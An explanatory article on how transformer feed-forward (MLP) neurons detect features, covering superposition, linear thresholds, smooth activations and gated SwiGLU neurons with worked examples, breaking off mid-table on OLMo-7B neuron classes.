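# How the feed-forward layers of transformers detect concepts and combine them across depth

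## Feed-forward blocks, features and superposition

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a score for every token that might come next. Between its input and output, it has a stack of layers with the same design but different weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position on its own. Researchers usually call the feed-forward block an MLP, for multilayer perceptron.

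The MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they have been harder to understand than the attention layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) laid out a method for working out from a transformer's weights what it computes. They worked mostly with small models that had no MLP blocks, which they called a major weakness. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer trained networks, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

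### One token through one layer

Take "bank" in the phrase "the river bank", and suppose that it forms a single token. The model looks up a vector for it, the embedding: a list of d numbers, where d runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update made by layer i as

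r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the vector that the attention block adds and m(i) the vector that the MLP block adds. The stream does no computing of its own. Whatever a block adds stays in the sum for all later blocks to read, unless one of them adds the opposite vector.

The attention block comes first and consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, reads the residual streams there through a linear map, and adds the weighted mix to the stream at the current position. At "bank", a head that attends one token back could add the information that the preceding word was "river". Without such a step, the MLP block at "bank" would have no access to "river".

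Before either block reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. In the common variant RMSNorm, the model divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all of them, √((1/d) Σ x_i²), and then applies a learned scale. The division keeps the residual stream's direction but removes its overall length, so how strongly a block reads a concept depends on how much else the stream contains.

The MLP block then takes the normalised vector x and computes

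MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b)

W_in is a matrix with one row per neuron and d columns. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The vector b holds one bias per neuron. The nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron's value separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and GELU is a similar but smooth function. W_out maps the result back to d dimensions.

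Splitting the matrices into rows and columns shows what a single neuron contributes. Let w_j be row j of W_in and v_j column j of W_out. Then

MLP(x) = Σ_j σ(w_j · x + b_j) v_j

The dot product w_j · x multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is large and positive when the vectors point in similar directions, so the neuron's input weights, w_j, are a pattern that the neuron compares with the residual stream. The value after σ is the neuron's activation. The neuron scales its fixed output vector, v_j, by this activation and adds the result to the stream. For example, a neuron's input weights might point partly towards "this token is *bank*" and partly towards "the previous word was *river*", with a bias low enough that only the two together produce a sizeable activation. Its output vector might stand for "the edge of a river". Many recent models, including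 Llama 3.1, use a gated variant in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, but the block's output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron.

After the last layer a final matrix turns the residual stream into scores for the next token.

### Features as directions

The imagined neuron takes something for granted: that "the previous word was *river*" corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, towards which a set of weights can point. In the usual model, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents by a direction f_i, and the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

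x ≈ Σ_i a_i f_i

where a_i says how strongly feature i is present. Of the very many features that the model can represent, only a few have a non-zero a_i at any one token. Most text mentions neither rivers nor Portuguese verbs nor tax law. Researchers call this property sparsity, and much of what follows depends on it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) separates two assumptions in this picture: that an activation vector decomposes into parts with independent meanings, and that those parts are directions which add. The second assumption, linearity, applies only to how features are mapped to activations. The features themselves may be complicated, non-linear functions of the text. Part of the evidence for linearity comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", a famous but contested result. Another reason to expect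 linearity is that a neuron takes a dot product, so it can detect a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction, but generally cannot if the feature is stored non-linearly.

The definition of a feature is less clear. Defining it as any function of the input is too broad, because "cat plus car" would then count as much as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand is too narrow, because a network may rely on regularities that nobody has noticed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, though they concede that this is slightly circular. The word "concept" fits only features that people can name.

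### More directions than dimensions

Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, which means that measuring along one picks up nothing from the other. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions. A residual stream of 10,000 dimensions could therefore represent 10,000 features without any overlap, which is few for a model that handles dozens of languages and a large share of recorded facts. It can represent far more if the directions are allowed to overlap slightly.

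In d dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with any fixed unit vector typically has size about 1/√d. Rotating the space leaves dot products unchanged, so we can assume the fixed vector lies along the first axis. The dot product is then the random vector's first coordinate. The random vector's squared coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. At d = 10,000 this is 0.01, which puts the two vectors within about half a degree of a right angle.

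Large overlaps are also very rare. The chance that two random unit vectors overlap by more than ε, in either direction, is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). Summing this chance over all pairs shows that roughly exp(dε²/4) directions can coexist with every pair overlapping by less than ε. For ε = 0.1, that is about 70 billion directions at d = 10,000 and about 22,000 at d = 4,000. At d = 1,000, the bound is lower than the 1,000 orthogonal axes the space already has. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, but the growth matters only when d is large or a larger ε is acceptable.

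Overlap has a price. Suppose that a neuron's input weights are exactly f_j. Its reading of the stream is

f_j · x = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (f_i · f_j)

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference from other active features. If k other features are active at strength 1 in random directions, their contributions partly cancel and leave an error of about √(k/d). With d = 10,000, a hundred active features give an error of about 0.1, and 2,500 give 0.5, half the size of the signal. For a given d, this error depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the model can represent, so sparsity makes superposition workable. A model with more features still has more readings that might go wrong. A nonlinearity helps further because a neuron with a suitable negative bias stays near zero for small spurious readings and responds only to large ones.

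Superposition, in its basic sense, is this use of overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix F with d rows, and there are more than d columns, then FᵀF has no inverse and no linear map can recover every a_i exactly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that the features a network actually represents can all be orthogonal until they outnumber the dimensions, after which some must overlap. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), features that are common, important or need precision tend to get the cleaner directions, while rare and unimportant ones can be packed together with little loss. Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed such packing in small networks trained on artificial sparse data, but cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real models.

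### Crowded streams and shared neurons

People use "superposition" for two claims, one of which can be true without the other. The first is that the residual stream, which has d dimensions, stores more than d features. The second is that an MLP block computes more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must each help compute several features.

Superposition in the residual stream is hard to avoid, even if each neuron detects only one concept. In a model of 50 layers, with four neurons per stream dimension in each block, the first 25 layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If each of those neurons detected a different concept and wrote one vector for it, the output vectors would still have to share the stream's d dimensions, and most of them would overlap.

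A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, even when features do not outnumber neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons and two features, and one feature produces the activations (2, 1) while the other produces (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, so each would look polysemantic if examined alone. Yet the two features fit into two dimensions, and a linear map separates them exactly. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it. Researchers also disagree about how common polysemanticity is in modern models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons in these models have one main function, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that his standard for a single meaning was too loose.

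### Why the neuron axes are special

The equations show why it makes sense to ask what neuron 4,017 responds to, but much less sense to ask the same about coordinate 4,017 of the residual stream.

Every block reads the stream through a matrix and writes to it through a matrix. Choose any rotation R, apply it to the stream, and compensate in the weights: multiply each writing matrix by R and each reading matrix by its inverse. The neurons receive W_in R⁻¹ R x, which is W_in x, the same as before. All the coordinates have changed and the model's behaviour has not, so the original coordinates had no special claim to meaning. (Normalisation complicates this slightly, since a separate learned scale for each coordinate does refer to the axes, but one can fold those scales into the neighbouring matrices.)

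The trick fails for neurons because σ acts on each one separately. For example, a ReLU turns the values (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes affects what the network computes. Interpretability researchers call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons, but does not guarantee it.

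Trained models depart from the theory in one respect. Tim Dettmers found that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model of 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier coordinates out of 1,280. When they rotated the trained model as described above, its loss barely changed. Models they trained with a different random rotation at every read and write learned just as well and had no outliers in the stream. Transformers evidently don't need special axes in the residual stream. The paper tentatively attributes the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

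### The tools, and three claims to test

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually collect its top-activating examples, the passages from a large body of text on which its activation is highest. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the text is in French. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses a component through ablation, which means setting the component to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and observing how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. A transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for an MLP block, trained to reproduce the block's output from its input,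 so it imitates the block's computation as well as the representation.

Ablation can also test whether neurons have a special status. Arora and colleagues searched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for the circuit behind subject–verb agreement, meaning a small set of components that preserves the behaviour when every other component is fixed at its average value. Circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. W_out maps the neuron activations to those outputs, so both come from the same blocks, and they suggest that the neurons' privileged basis explains the difference in size.

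The picture of MLP blocks as detectors of concepts comes down to three claims about trained models:

- Neurons test. A neuron's input weights line up with features in the residual stream, and its activation rises when their weighted sum passes a threshold.
- Neurons write. The output vector that a neuron adds has a meaning of its own, as a feature for later layers or as a push towards certain next tokens.
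- Layers compose. Neurons in later layers take those written features as inputs, and so detect things that no single earlier neuron could.

The arithmetic behind all three follows from the equations for any weights, but only evidence from trained models can show whether w_j or v_j corresponds to anything a person could name.

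## A single neuron as a soft linear test

Before its nonlinearity, a neuron computes one number, the pre-activation z = w · x + b, from its input weights w, its bias b and the normalised residual stream x. If the stream is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = Σ a_i f_i, then the dot product splits into one term per feature:

z = Σ_i a_i (w · f_i) + b

Each active feature contributes its strength a_i times w · f_i, the overlap between its direction and the neuron's input weights. A feature with a positive overlap counts towards activation, one with a negative overlap counts against it, and one orthogonal to w has no effect. The bias sets how large the total must be for the neuron to activate. For example, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1.5 outputs zero until the contributions add up to more than 1.5.

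*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) illustrates this with an imagined neuron for the name Michael Jordan. Suppose that f1 and f2 are orthogonal unit vectors representing the first name Michael and the last name Jordan, and that an attention head has already copied "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A neuron with w = f1 + f2 has an overlap of 1 with each name. If its bias is −1.5, the pre-activation is −1.5 when neither name is present, −0.5 for Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan, and 0.5 for Michael Jordan. Sanderson and Sun chose a bias of −1, which gives the tidier values −1, 0 and 1, but a single name then puts the neuron exactly at its threshold, where a small disturbance can activate it.

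The inputs for which z = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a line in a plane. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and b shifts the hyperplane away from the origin. An input's distance from the hyperplane is |z| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The neuron's margin is the smallest |z| among the cases it must distinguish, here 0.5. Since ‖w‖ = √2, the nearest cases lie about 0.35 from the hyperplane. Doubling both w and b doubles the margin but leaves these distances unchanged, so it can make a gradual activation function respond more sharply but doesn't make the neuron more robust to errors in its input.

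Early artificial neurons output only 0 or 1, depending on which side of the hyperplane the input fell. *From Two-Class Linear Discriminant Analysis to Interpretable Multilayer Perceptron Design* (2020) describes several older networks built from such units and points out that a ReLU also preserves distance from the hyperplane. On the positive side, a ReLU outputs z itself, so later layers receive information about how strongly the input matched, as well as whether it matched.

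### Logical functions

Suppose features are either absent (0) or present (1) and their directions are orthogonal. Setting w = Σ c_i f_i then gives feature i a weight of exactly c_i. If n features each have weight 1, z is the number of them present plus the bias. A bias of −(k − 0.5) makes z positive exactly when at least k of them are present, which computes OR when k = 1 and AND when k = n. A feature with a negative weight can keep z from becoming positive even when another feature is present.

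| Test | Weights | Bias | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1, 1 | −0.5 | the token is "color" or "colour" |
| A and B | 1, 1 | −1.5 | the token is "die" and the text is German |
| At least 3 of 5 | 1 for each | −2.5 | enough signs that the text is French |
| A but not B | 1, −1 | −0.5 | program code, but not a comment |

The last row has a parallel in trained models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for neurons that respond to particular features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Many of the neurons they found that respond to programming languages stayed inactive inside comments.

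A single ReLU neuron can compute AND exactly. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. For n inputs, the bias becomes −n + 1. A single neuron can also detect whether at least one feature is present, but its output depends on how many are. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) gives 0.5 for one feature and 1.5 for two. Giving the same output in both cases takes two neurons. If s is the number of features present, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) gives 0, 1 and 1 for s = 0, 1 and 2.

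An AND of many features is also more fragile than an AND of two. With n weights of 1, ‖w‖ is √n, and the nearest cases lie 0.5/√n from the boundary. This distance falls from 0.35 for two features to 0.16 for ten.

### Why one neuron cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two features is present. Suppose that a neuron with weights c1 and c2 and bias b had a positive pre-activation in exactly those cases. The two cases with one feature present would require

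c1 + b > 0 and c2 + b > 0

while the cases with neither and with both would require

b ≤ 0 and c1 + c2 + b ≤ 0

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives c1 + c2 + 2b > 0, and adding the second pair gives c1 + c2 + 2b ≤ 0. These results contradict each other, so no such weights exist.

Of the sixteen possible yes/no functions of two inputs, a linear test can compute all but exclusive-or and its negation. The four input cases are the corners of a parallelogram, and both of these functions require separating one pair of opposite corners from the other, which no straight line can do. A wider residual stream doesn't help, since the four points still lie in one plane. Networks compute these two functions by combining neurons or by using gated neurons, which multiply two readings.

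### Smooth activation functions

A ReLU has a sharp threshold, but most language models use smoother activation functions. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes ReLU, GELU and SiLU in one form, as z multiplied by a gate that rises from 0 to 1. The ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. GELU's gate is Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and SiLU's is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

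| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1.5 | 0 | −0.100 | −0.274 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.311 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.400 | 1.226 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU from a random gate that passes z on with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs zero, which gives an average output of zΦ(z). *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) relates GELU to a ReLU whose threshold varies according to a standard normal distribution. The average output of that ReLU is zΦ(z) + φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. GELU keeps only the first term, so its output is still zero at z = 0.

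With GELU, the Michael Jordan neuron gives 0.35 for the full name, −0.15 for one name and −0.10 for neither. Compared with a ReLU, the correct case adds less of the neuron's output vector to the stream, and the wrong cases subtract a little of it instead of adding nothing. SiLU can go further below zero. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives its minimum as about −0.28, near z = −1.28.

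Larger weights reduce the blur. If w and b are both four times as large, the pre-activations become −6, −2 and 2, and GELU maps them to roughly 0, −0.05 and 1.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that GELU becomes a ReLU as the width of the normal distribution in its gate shrinks to zero. Scaling up the weights and bias has the same effect, except that it also enlarges the output, which a smaller output vector can offset. In the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found large input weights together with strongly negative biases mostly in the early layers. They had predicted this pattern for neurons that detect specific word sequences in superposition, though weight statistics alone don't show what any neuron detects.

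The exclusive-or proof concerns the sign of z, so it doesn't rule out detecting exclusive-or from the sign of the activation, which the dip makes possible. A GELU neuron with two weights of 3.25 and a bias of −4 outputs about 0 with neither feature, −0.17 with one and 2.48 with both, so its activation is clearly negative only when exactly one feature is present. To use this, a later layer would have to pick out the small negative value while ignoring a positive one almost fifteen times as large.

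A sharp threshold doesn't seem essential for good performance. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests on small networks, GELU did slightly better than ReLU, with error rates of 7.89% against 8.16% on a standard image-classification task.

### Graded features

Even a sharp threshold gives an imprecise test if the features vary in strength. The Michael Jordan neuron depends only on the sum of the strengths of "Michael" and "Jordan". It does not activate when both names are present at 0.7, since the sum is 1.4, but it does activate when "Michael" alone is present at 1.6.

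No choice of positive weights removes this problem, because a strong enough feature can always make up for the absence of the other. A linear AND therefore works only when feature strengths stay within a limited range. With equal weights, a feature's maximum strength must be less than twice the minimum at which it counts as present. For example, if strengths range from 0.8 to 1.2, one name contributes at most 1.2 and two contribute at least 1.6, so a threshold of 1.4 separates the two cases with a margin of 0.2 on each side.

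Some features probably meet this condition much better than others. Gurnee and colleagues contrast the phrase "social security" with the property of being in French. To detect the phrase, a neuron needs only the current token and the one before it, and its activations with and without the phrase should be clearly separated. Evidence that a text is in French may come from many weak signs. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model may treat such a property as a continuous quantity, related to how probable it is, even though people would consider it yes or no.

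### Interference from other features

So far, the stream has contained only the two names. Now suppose that 100 other features are also active at strength 1, in random directions. Weights of length 1 would pick up interference with a standard deviation of about √(100/d), as calculated earlier. This neuron's weights have length √2, so the standard deviation is about √(200/d).

The largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has a stream of 4,096 dimensions and the smallest one of 512. At those widths, and treating the noise as normally distributed, the neuron with bias −1.5 would make these errors:

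| | d = 4,096 | d = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Full name present, neuron inactive | 1% | 21% |
| One name present, neuron active | 1% | 21% |
| Neither present, neuron active | practically never | 0.8% |

The narrow model's 0.8% is worse than it looks because almost all tokens belong to the last row. If the full name occurred once in every 100,000 tokens, the neuron would activate wrongly about 800 times for each occurrence. In the wide model, most errors would come from other Michaels and other Jordans.

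The choice of bias matters more when there is noise. At d = 4,096 with a bias of −1, a single name would activate the neuron half the time, and the neuron's average output would be 0.09, compared with 1 for the full name. With a bias of −1.5, these averages are about 0.001 and 0.5. Scaling up w and b together would not change the error rates, because it would scale the signal and the noise equally.

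These figures assume random directions, equal strengths and features that occur independently. A trained model can do better, partly because w need not equal f1 + f2. If the same 100 features always interfered, the neuron could remove their influence by using weights orthogonal to all of them. Making f1 + f2 orthogonal to those features would preserve, on average, 98% of its squared length at d = 4,096 and 80% at d = 512, so slightly larger weights would restore the signal. A neuron's weights can't be orthogonal to every unwanted feature when the features outnumber the dimensions, but training can prioritize the features that often occur with the name.

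Training also shapes the feature directions. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features A and B. In alternating interference, B is active without A and produces a weak false reading of A, which a threshold can remove. In simultaneous interference, both are active and B distorts the reading of A, which a threshold handles poorly. In small networks trained on artificial data, the directions that overlap tend to belong to features that don't occur together. Simultaneous interference hardly matters for rare, independent features, because if each occurs with probability p, both occur together with probability p².

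Real features, however, are not independent, and related ones may push a neuron in the same direction. In the wide model, a typical random feature contributes about 0.02, positive or negative, to the Michael Jordan neuron. A hundred contributions with random signs usually leave an error of about 0.2, but if they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 2, enough to activate the neuron when neither name is present. The 1% figure therefore illustrates how width helps, but real neurons could have much lower or much higher error rates.

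Interference also explains why a feature can be easy for a linear probe to find but hard for a neuron to use. Hänni and colleagues call a feature linearly separable if some hyperplane separates all inputs with the feature from all those without it, however narrow the gap. Their stricter definition requires a linear readout that is within ε of 1 when the feature is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent. Features that meet the stricter definition with a small ε can serve as inputs to further ANDs and ORs. They prove that in some cases where features are only linearly separable, no MLP layer can make even the AND of two of them linearly separable.

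### Normalisation moves the threshold

Let r be the root mean square by which the model divides the residual stream before a neuron reads it. If x now stands for the stream before this division, the condition for a positive pre-activation is

w · x / r + b > 0, which is the same as w · x > −b r

The bias is fixed, so the threshold on the original stream rises and falls with r.

Suppose the weights of the Michael Jordan neuron are scaled so that the two names contribute 2 to its pre-activation when 102 features are active, the two names and 100 others. If 204 features are active, the residual stream vector is about √2 times as long, and normalisation divides every feature's contribution by that factor. The two names then contribute only 1.41, which is below the threshold of 1.5. The noise is no larger than before, because there are about twice as many other features but each contributes less.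 At d = 4,096, the neuron would activate on only about a third of the occurrences of the full name.

Some models have no biases in their MLP blocks. In these models, a feature that is active at every token can act as a bias, because it always contributes to z. Normalisation shrinks this contribution along with all the others, so a larger residual stream norm weakens the activation without changing the sign of z.

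### From a linear test to a concept

The equations show that every neuron performs a linear test, but not that it tests for something a person would recognise. The equation for z includes a term for every feature that isn't orthogonal to w, and the features with large terms need not be related. When feature directions outnumber dimensions, the same w can also generally be written as many different combinations of them.

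*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) studied a small transformer trained to judge whether logical formulas can be satisfied. For each of a group of neurons in the model's second MLP block, the paper fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes/no questions about the input, to predict whether the neuron's activation was high. The readout combined these neurons roughly as an OR, so any one of them, if active enough, could make the model answer "satisfiable". The task is itself logical and has few relevant features, so tidy tests are more likely here than in a general language model.

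In language models the results are more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to one of 21 two-word expressions, such as "social security" or "prime factors", but not to either of its words paired with a different word. They found many that made this distinction almost perfectly, as an AND neuron would. From this test alone, each neuron would have seemed to detect a single expression, but on a much wider range of text each also responded to a large variety of unrelated word sequences.

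A neuron can also respond to a consistent pattern that is largely grammatical but doesn't match any standard grammatical category. One neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was active on every passive verb in the test data, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles used to modify nouns. Another responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones.

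## Gated neurons: two readings multiplied

The neurons described so far compare the residual stream with one set of input weights. In Llama, Qwen and most other recent open models, each neuron has two sets, w_gate and w_up, and multiplies the two results:

h = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

The neuron then adds hv to the stream, where v is its output vector. The gate reading, g, is w_gate · x, and the second reading, u, is w_up · x. Only the gate reading passes through SiLU. The second reading enters the product unchanged, so the activation h can be large and negative, which is impossible for a ReLU or GELU neuron.

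Researchers call this design SwiGLU, a name that combines Swish, another term for SiLU, with GLU, short for "gated linear unit". Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit in 2016, with a sigmoid, whose output runs from 0 to 1, as the gate. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tested several versions in the transformer's MLP block, including ones with ReLU, GELU and SiLU gates. The GELU and SiLU versions outperformed ordinary blocks, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, Llama and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. It is less clear why gating helps. Shazeer credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

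A gated block has three weight matrices instead of two, so it has two thirds as many neurons for the same number of parameters. OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, has 11,008 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or about 2.7 neurons per dimension instead of the usual four.

### Four combinations of signs

Each reading can be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

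| Gate reading g | Second reading u | SiLU(g) | Activation h | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | adds the output vector strongly |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | subtracts it strongly |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 | subtracts it slightly |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 | adds it slightly |

When the gate is open (g > 0), the sign of the second reading determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. When the gate is closed (g < 0), the neuron still passes a small fraction of the second reading, with its sign reversed. This is why two negative readings produce a positive activation in the last row.

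The leak is largest when the gate is only just closed, at g = −1.28, where SiLU has its minimum and the gate passes 28% of the second reading. The gate passes about 3% at g = −5 and almost nothing at g = −10. Ignoring sign, SiLU(z) is e^z times as large as SiLU(−z), so an open gate at g = 3 passes 20 times as much as a closed one at g = −3, but a gate at g = 1 passes only 2.7 times as much as one at g = −1.

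There is some evidence that models use the negative part of smooth activation functions. In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied a small group of neurons that are unusually good at telling similar inputs apart. Pairs of similar inputs produced very different negative values in these neurons, especially in early layers. Setting only these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero made the model substantially worse at predicting text and sharply reduced its scores on two grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons outside the group left grammar largely intact, even when it harmed overall prediction just as much, and did more damage on tests unrelated to grammar. The harm to grammar was therefore not just a side effect of a generally weaker model.

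### Two poles

Researchers call the two signs of a gated neuron's activation its poles. The neuron adds v at the positive pole and −v at the negative pole. The inputs that produce the two poles may have little in common.

Which pole we call positive is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both w_up and v reverses the sign of h but leaves hv unchanged, so the model behaves the same. Ordinary neurons lack this symmetry. A list of a gated neuron's highest activations therefore covers only one pole, which may not be the more important one.

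One OLMo-7B neuron has stronger negative activations than positive ones. In a sample of 20 million tokens, its most negative activation was −6.14 and its largest positive activation was 2.67. Its output vector points away from the word "when". Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, concluded that the neuron's negative activations promote "when" by subtracting this vector. The top positive examples would show only contexts where the neuron suppresses "when".

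Separating the poles can still be too coarse, because each pole combines an open-gate case with a closed-gate case. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presented a tool that collects the strongest examples for each of the four sign combinations. It illustrated the tool with a neuron in OLMo-7B's final layer whose output vector points towards "again" and whose two sets of input weights both point away from it. On 67.7% of tokens, the gate reading was positive and the second reading negative, although the similarity of the input weights suggests that the two readings should usually have the same sign. With this combination of signs, the neuron subtracted "again", and the next word in the strongest examples was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

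Both readings were negative on 17.3% of tokens. The strongest of these cases were often where "again" was the correct or a plausible next word, for example after "once". The stream already contained some evidence for "again", which made both readings negative, and the leak through the closed gate added more evidence. These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes were 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of its strongest activations of either sign would have missed them. Since the closed gate can pass at most 28% of the second reading, that reading must have been about −5.7 or lower to produce an activation of 1.58.

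This is a single neuron in a final layer, and text examples cannot show how much the model's predictions depend on its leak. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied activations on a larger scale in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which splits each MLP block into many smaller ones and uses only some of them for each token. They found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, so both poles matter. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Activations with two negative readings tend to be weak, so many were probably among those removed. Still, a small change in the average could hide a large effect on a few kinds of prediction, such as "again" after "once".

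Nick Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B estimates how many poles, rather than whole neurons, have one main job, because a neuron's poles can differ so much. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the audit in *I Can See Everything*.

### How far the hyperplane picture still fits

The gate by itself is still the soft linear test of the previous section, with a boundary at g = 0. The second reading, u, is a signed measurement with no threshold. The activation h depends on both, so two inputs with the same gate reading can produce activations of opposite sign. The hyperplanes g = 0 and u = 0 divide the input space into four parts, and h is positive in two opposite regions.

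Multiplying the two readings makes some tests easier. Suppose that a neuron's gate weights read the "Michael" direction, its second weights read the "Jordan" direction, and the two directions are orthogonal. With both names present at strength 1, the activation is SiLU(1) × 1 = 0.73. If either name is absent, one factor is zero and so is the product, so the neuron computes AND without a bias. It also works better when features vary in strength. It gives 0.33 when both names are present at 0.7 and 0 for "Michael" alone at 1.6, two cases that the ordinary neuron got wrong.

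A single gated neuron can also compute the exclusive-or of two features if one of its readings includes a constant. Let s be the number of these features present. If g = s and u = 2 − s, the activation is 0.73 when s = 1 and 0 when s is 0 or 2. The constant 2 can come from a bias or from a feature active at every token.

The second reading has no threshold, so interference from other features can reach the neuron's output. With 100 other active features and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, interference gives that reading a typical error of about 0.16. When "Michael" is present without "Jordan", the gate is open and the neuron typically outputs about 0.11, positive or negative. An ordinary neuron with a bias of −1.5 would output exactly zero in about 99% of such cases.

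If w_gate and w_up were identical, the activation would be g × SiLU(g), which depends on a single reading and is never negative, so the neuron would have only one pole. In the twelve gated models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the two sets of weights are mostly close to orthogonal, so most neurons read two different directions.

Two orthogonal sets of weights can detect the same concept. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each lies only 45 degrees from (1, 1). A neuron that used only the first vector would respond to half of all directions in that plane. A gated neuron that uses both responds strongly and positively only in the quarter where both readings are positive. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In one OLMo-7B neuron, both sets of input weights favour words such as "here", although they are almost exactly orthogonal. The neuron's largest positive activation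 comes after "here or", where it promotes "there".

### Strengthening and weakening a direction

A neuron's output vector may point in nearly the same direction as one of its sets of input weights. The neuron then changes the strength of something it has just read. Gerstner and Schütze sorted every neuron into six classes according to the cosines between these vectors. The cosine is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1, and they counted two vectors as aligned if it exceeded 0.5, or as opposed if it was below −0.5. For the gate weights, they ignored its sign. These are the totals for OLMo-7B:

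| Class | How the output vector relates to the input weights | Main effect with an open gate | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | aligned with w_up, and with w_gate up to sign | strengthens a direction that both sets read | 260 (0.1%) |
| Conditional enrichment | aligned with w_up only | strengthens the direction that w_up reads | 122,347 (34.7%) |
| Depletion | opposed to w_up, and aligned with w_gate up to sign | weakens a direction that both sets read | 847 (0.2%) |
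| Conditional depletion | opposed to w_up only | weakens the direction that w_up reads | 12,483 (3.5%) |
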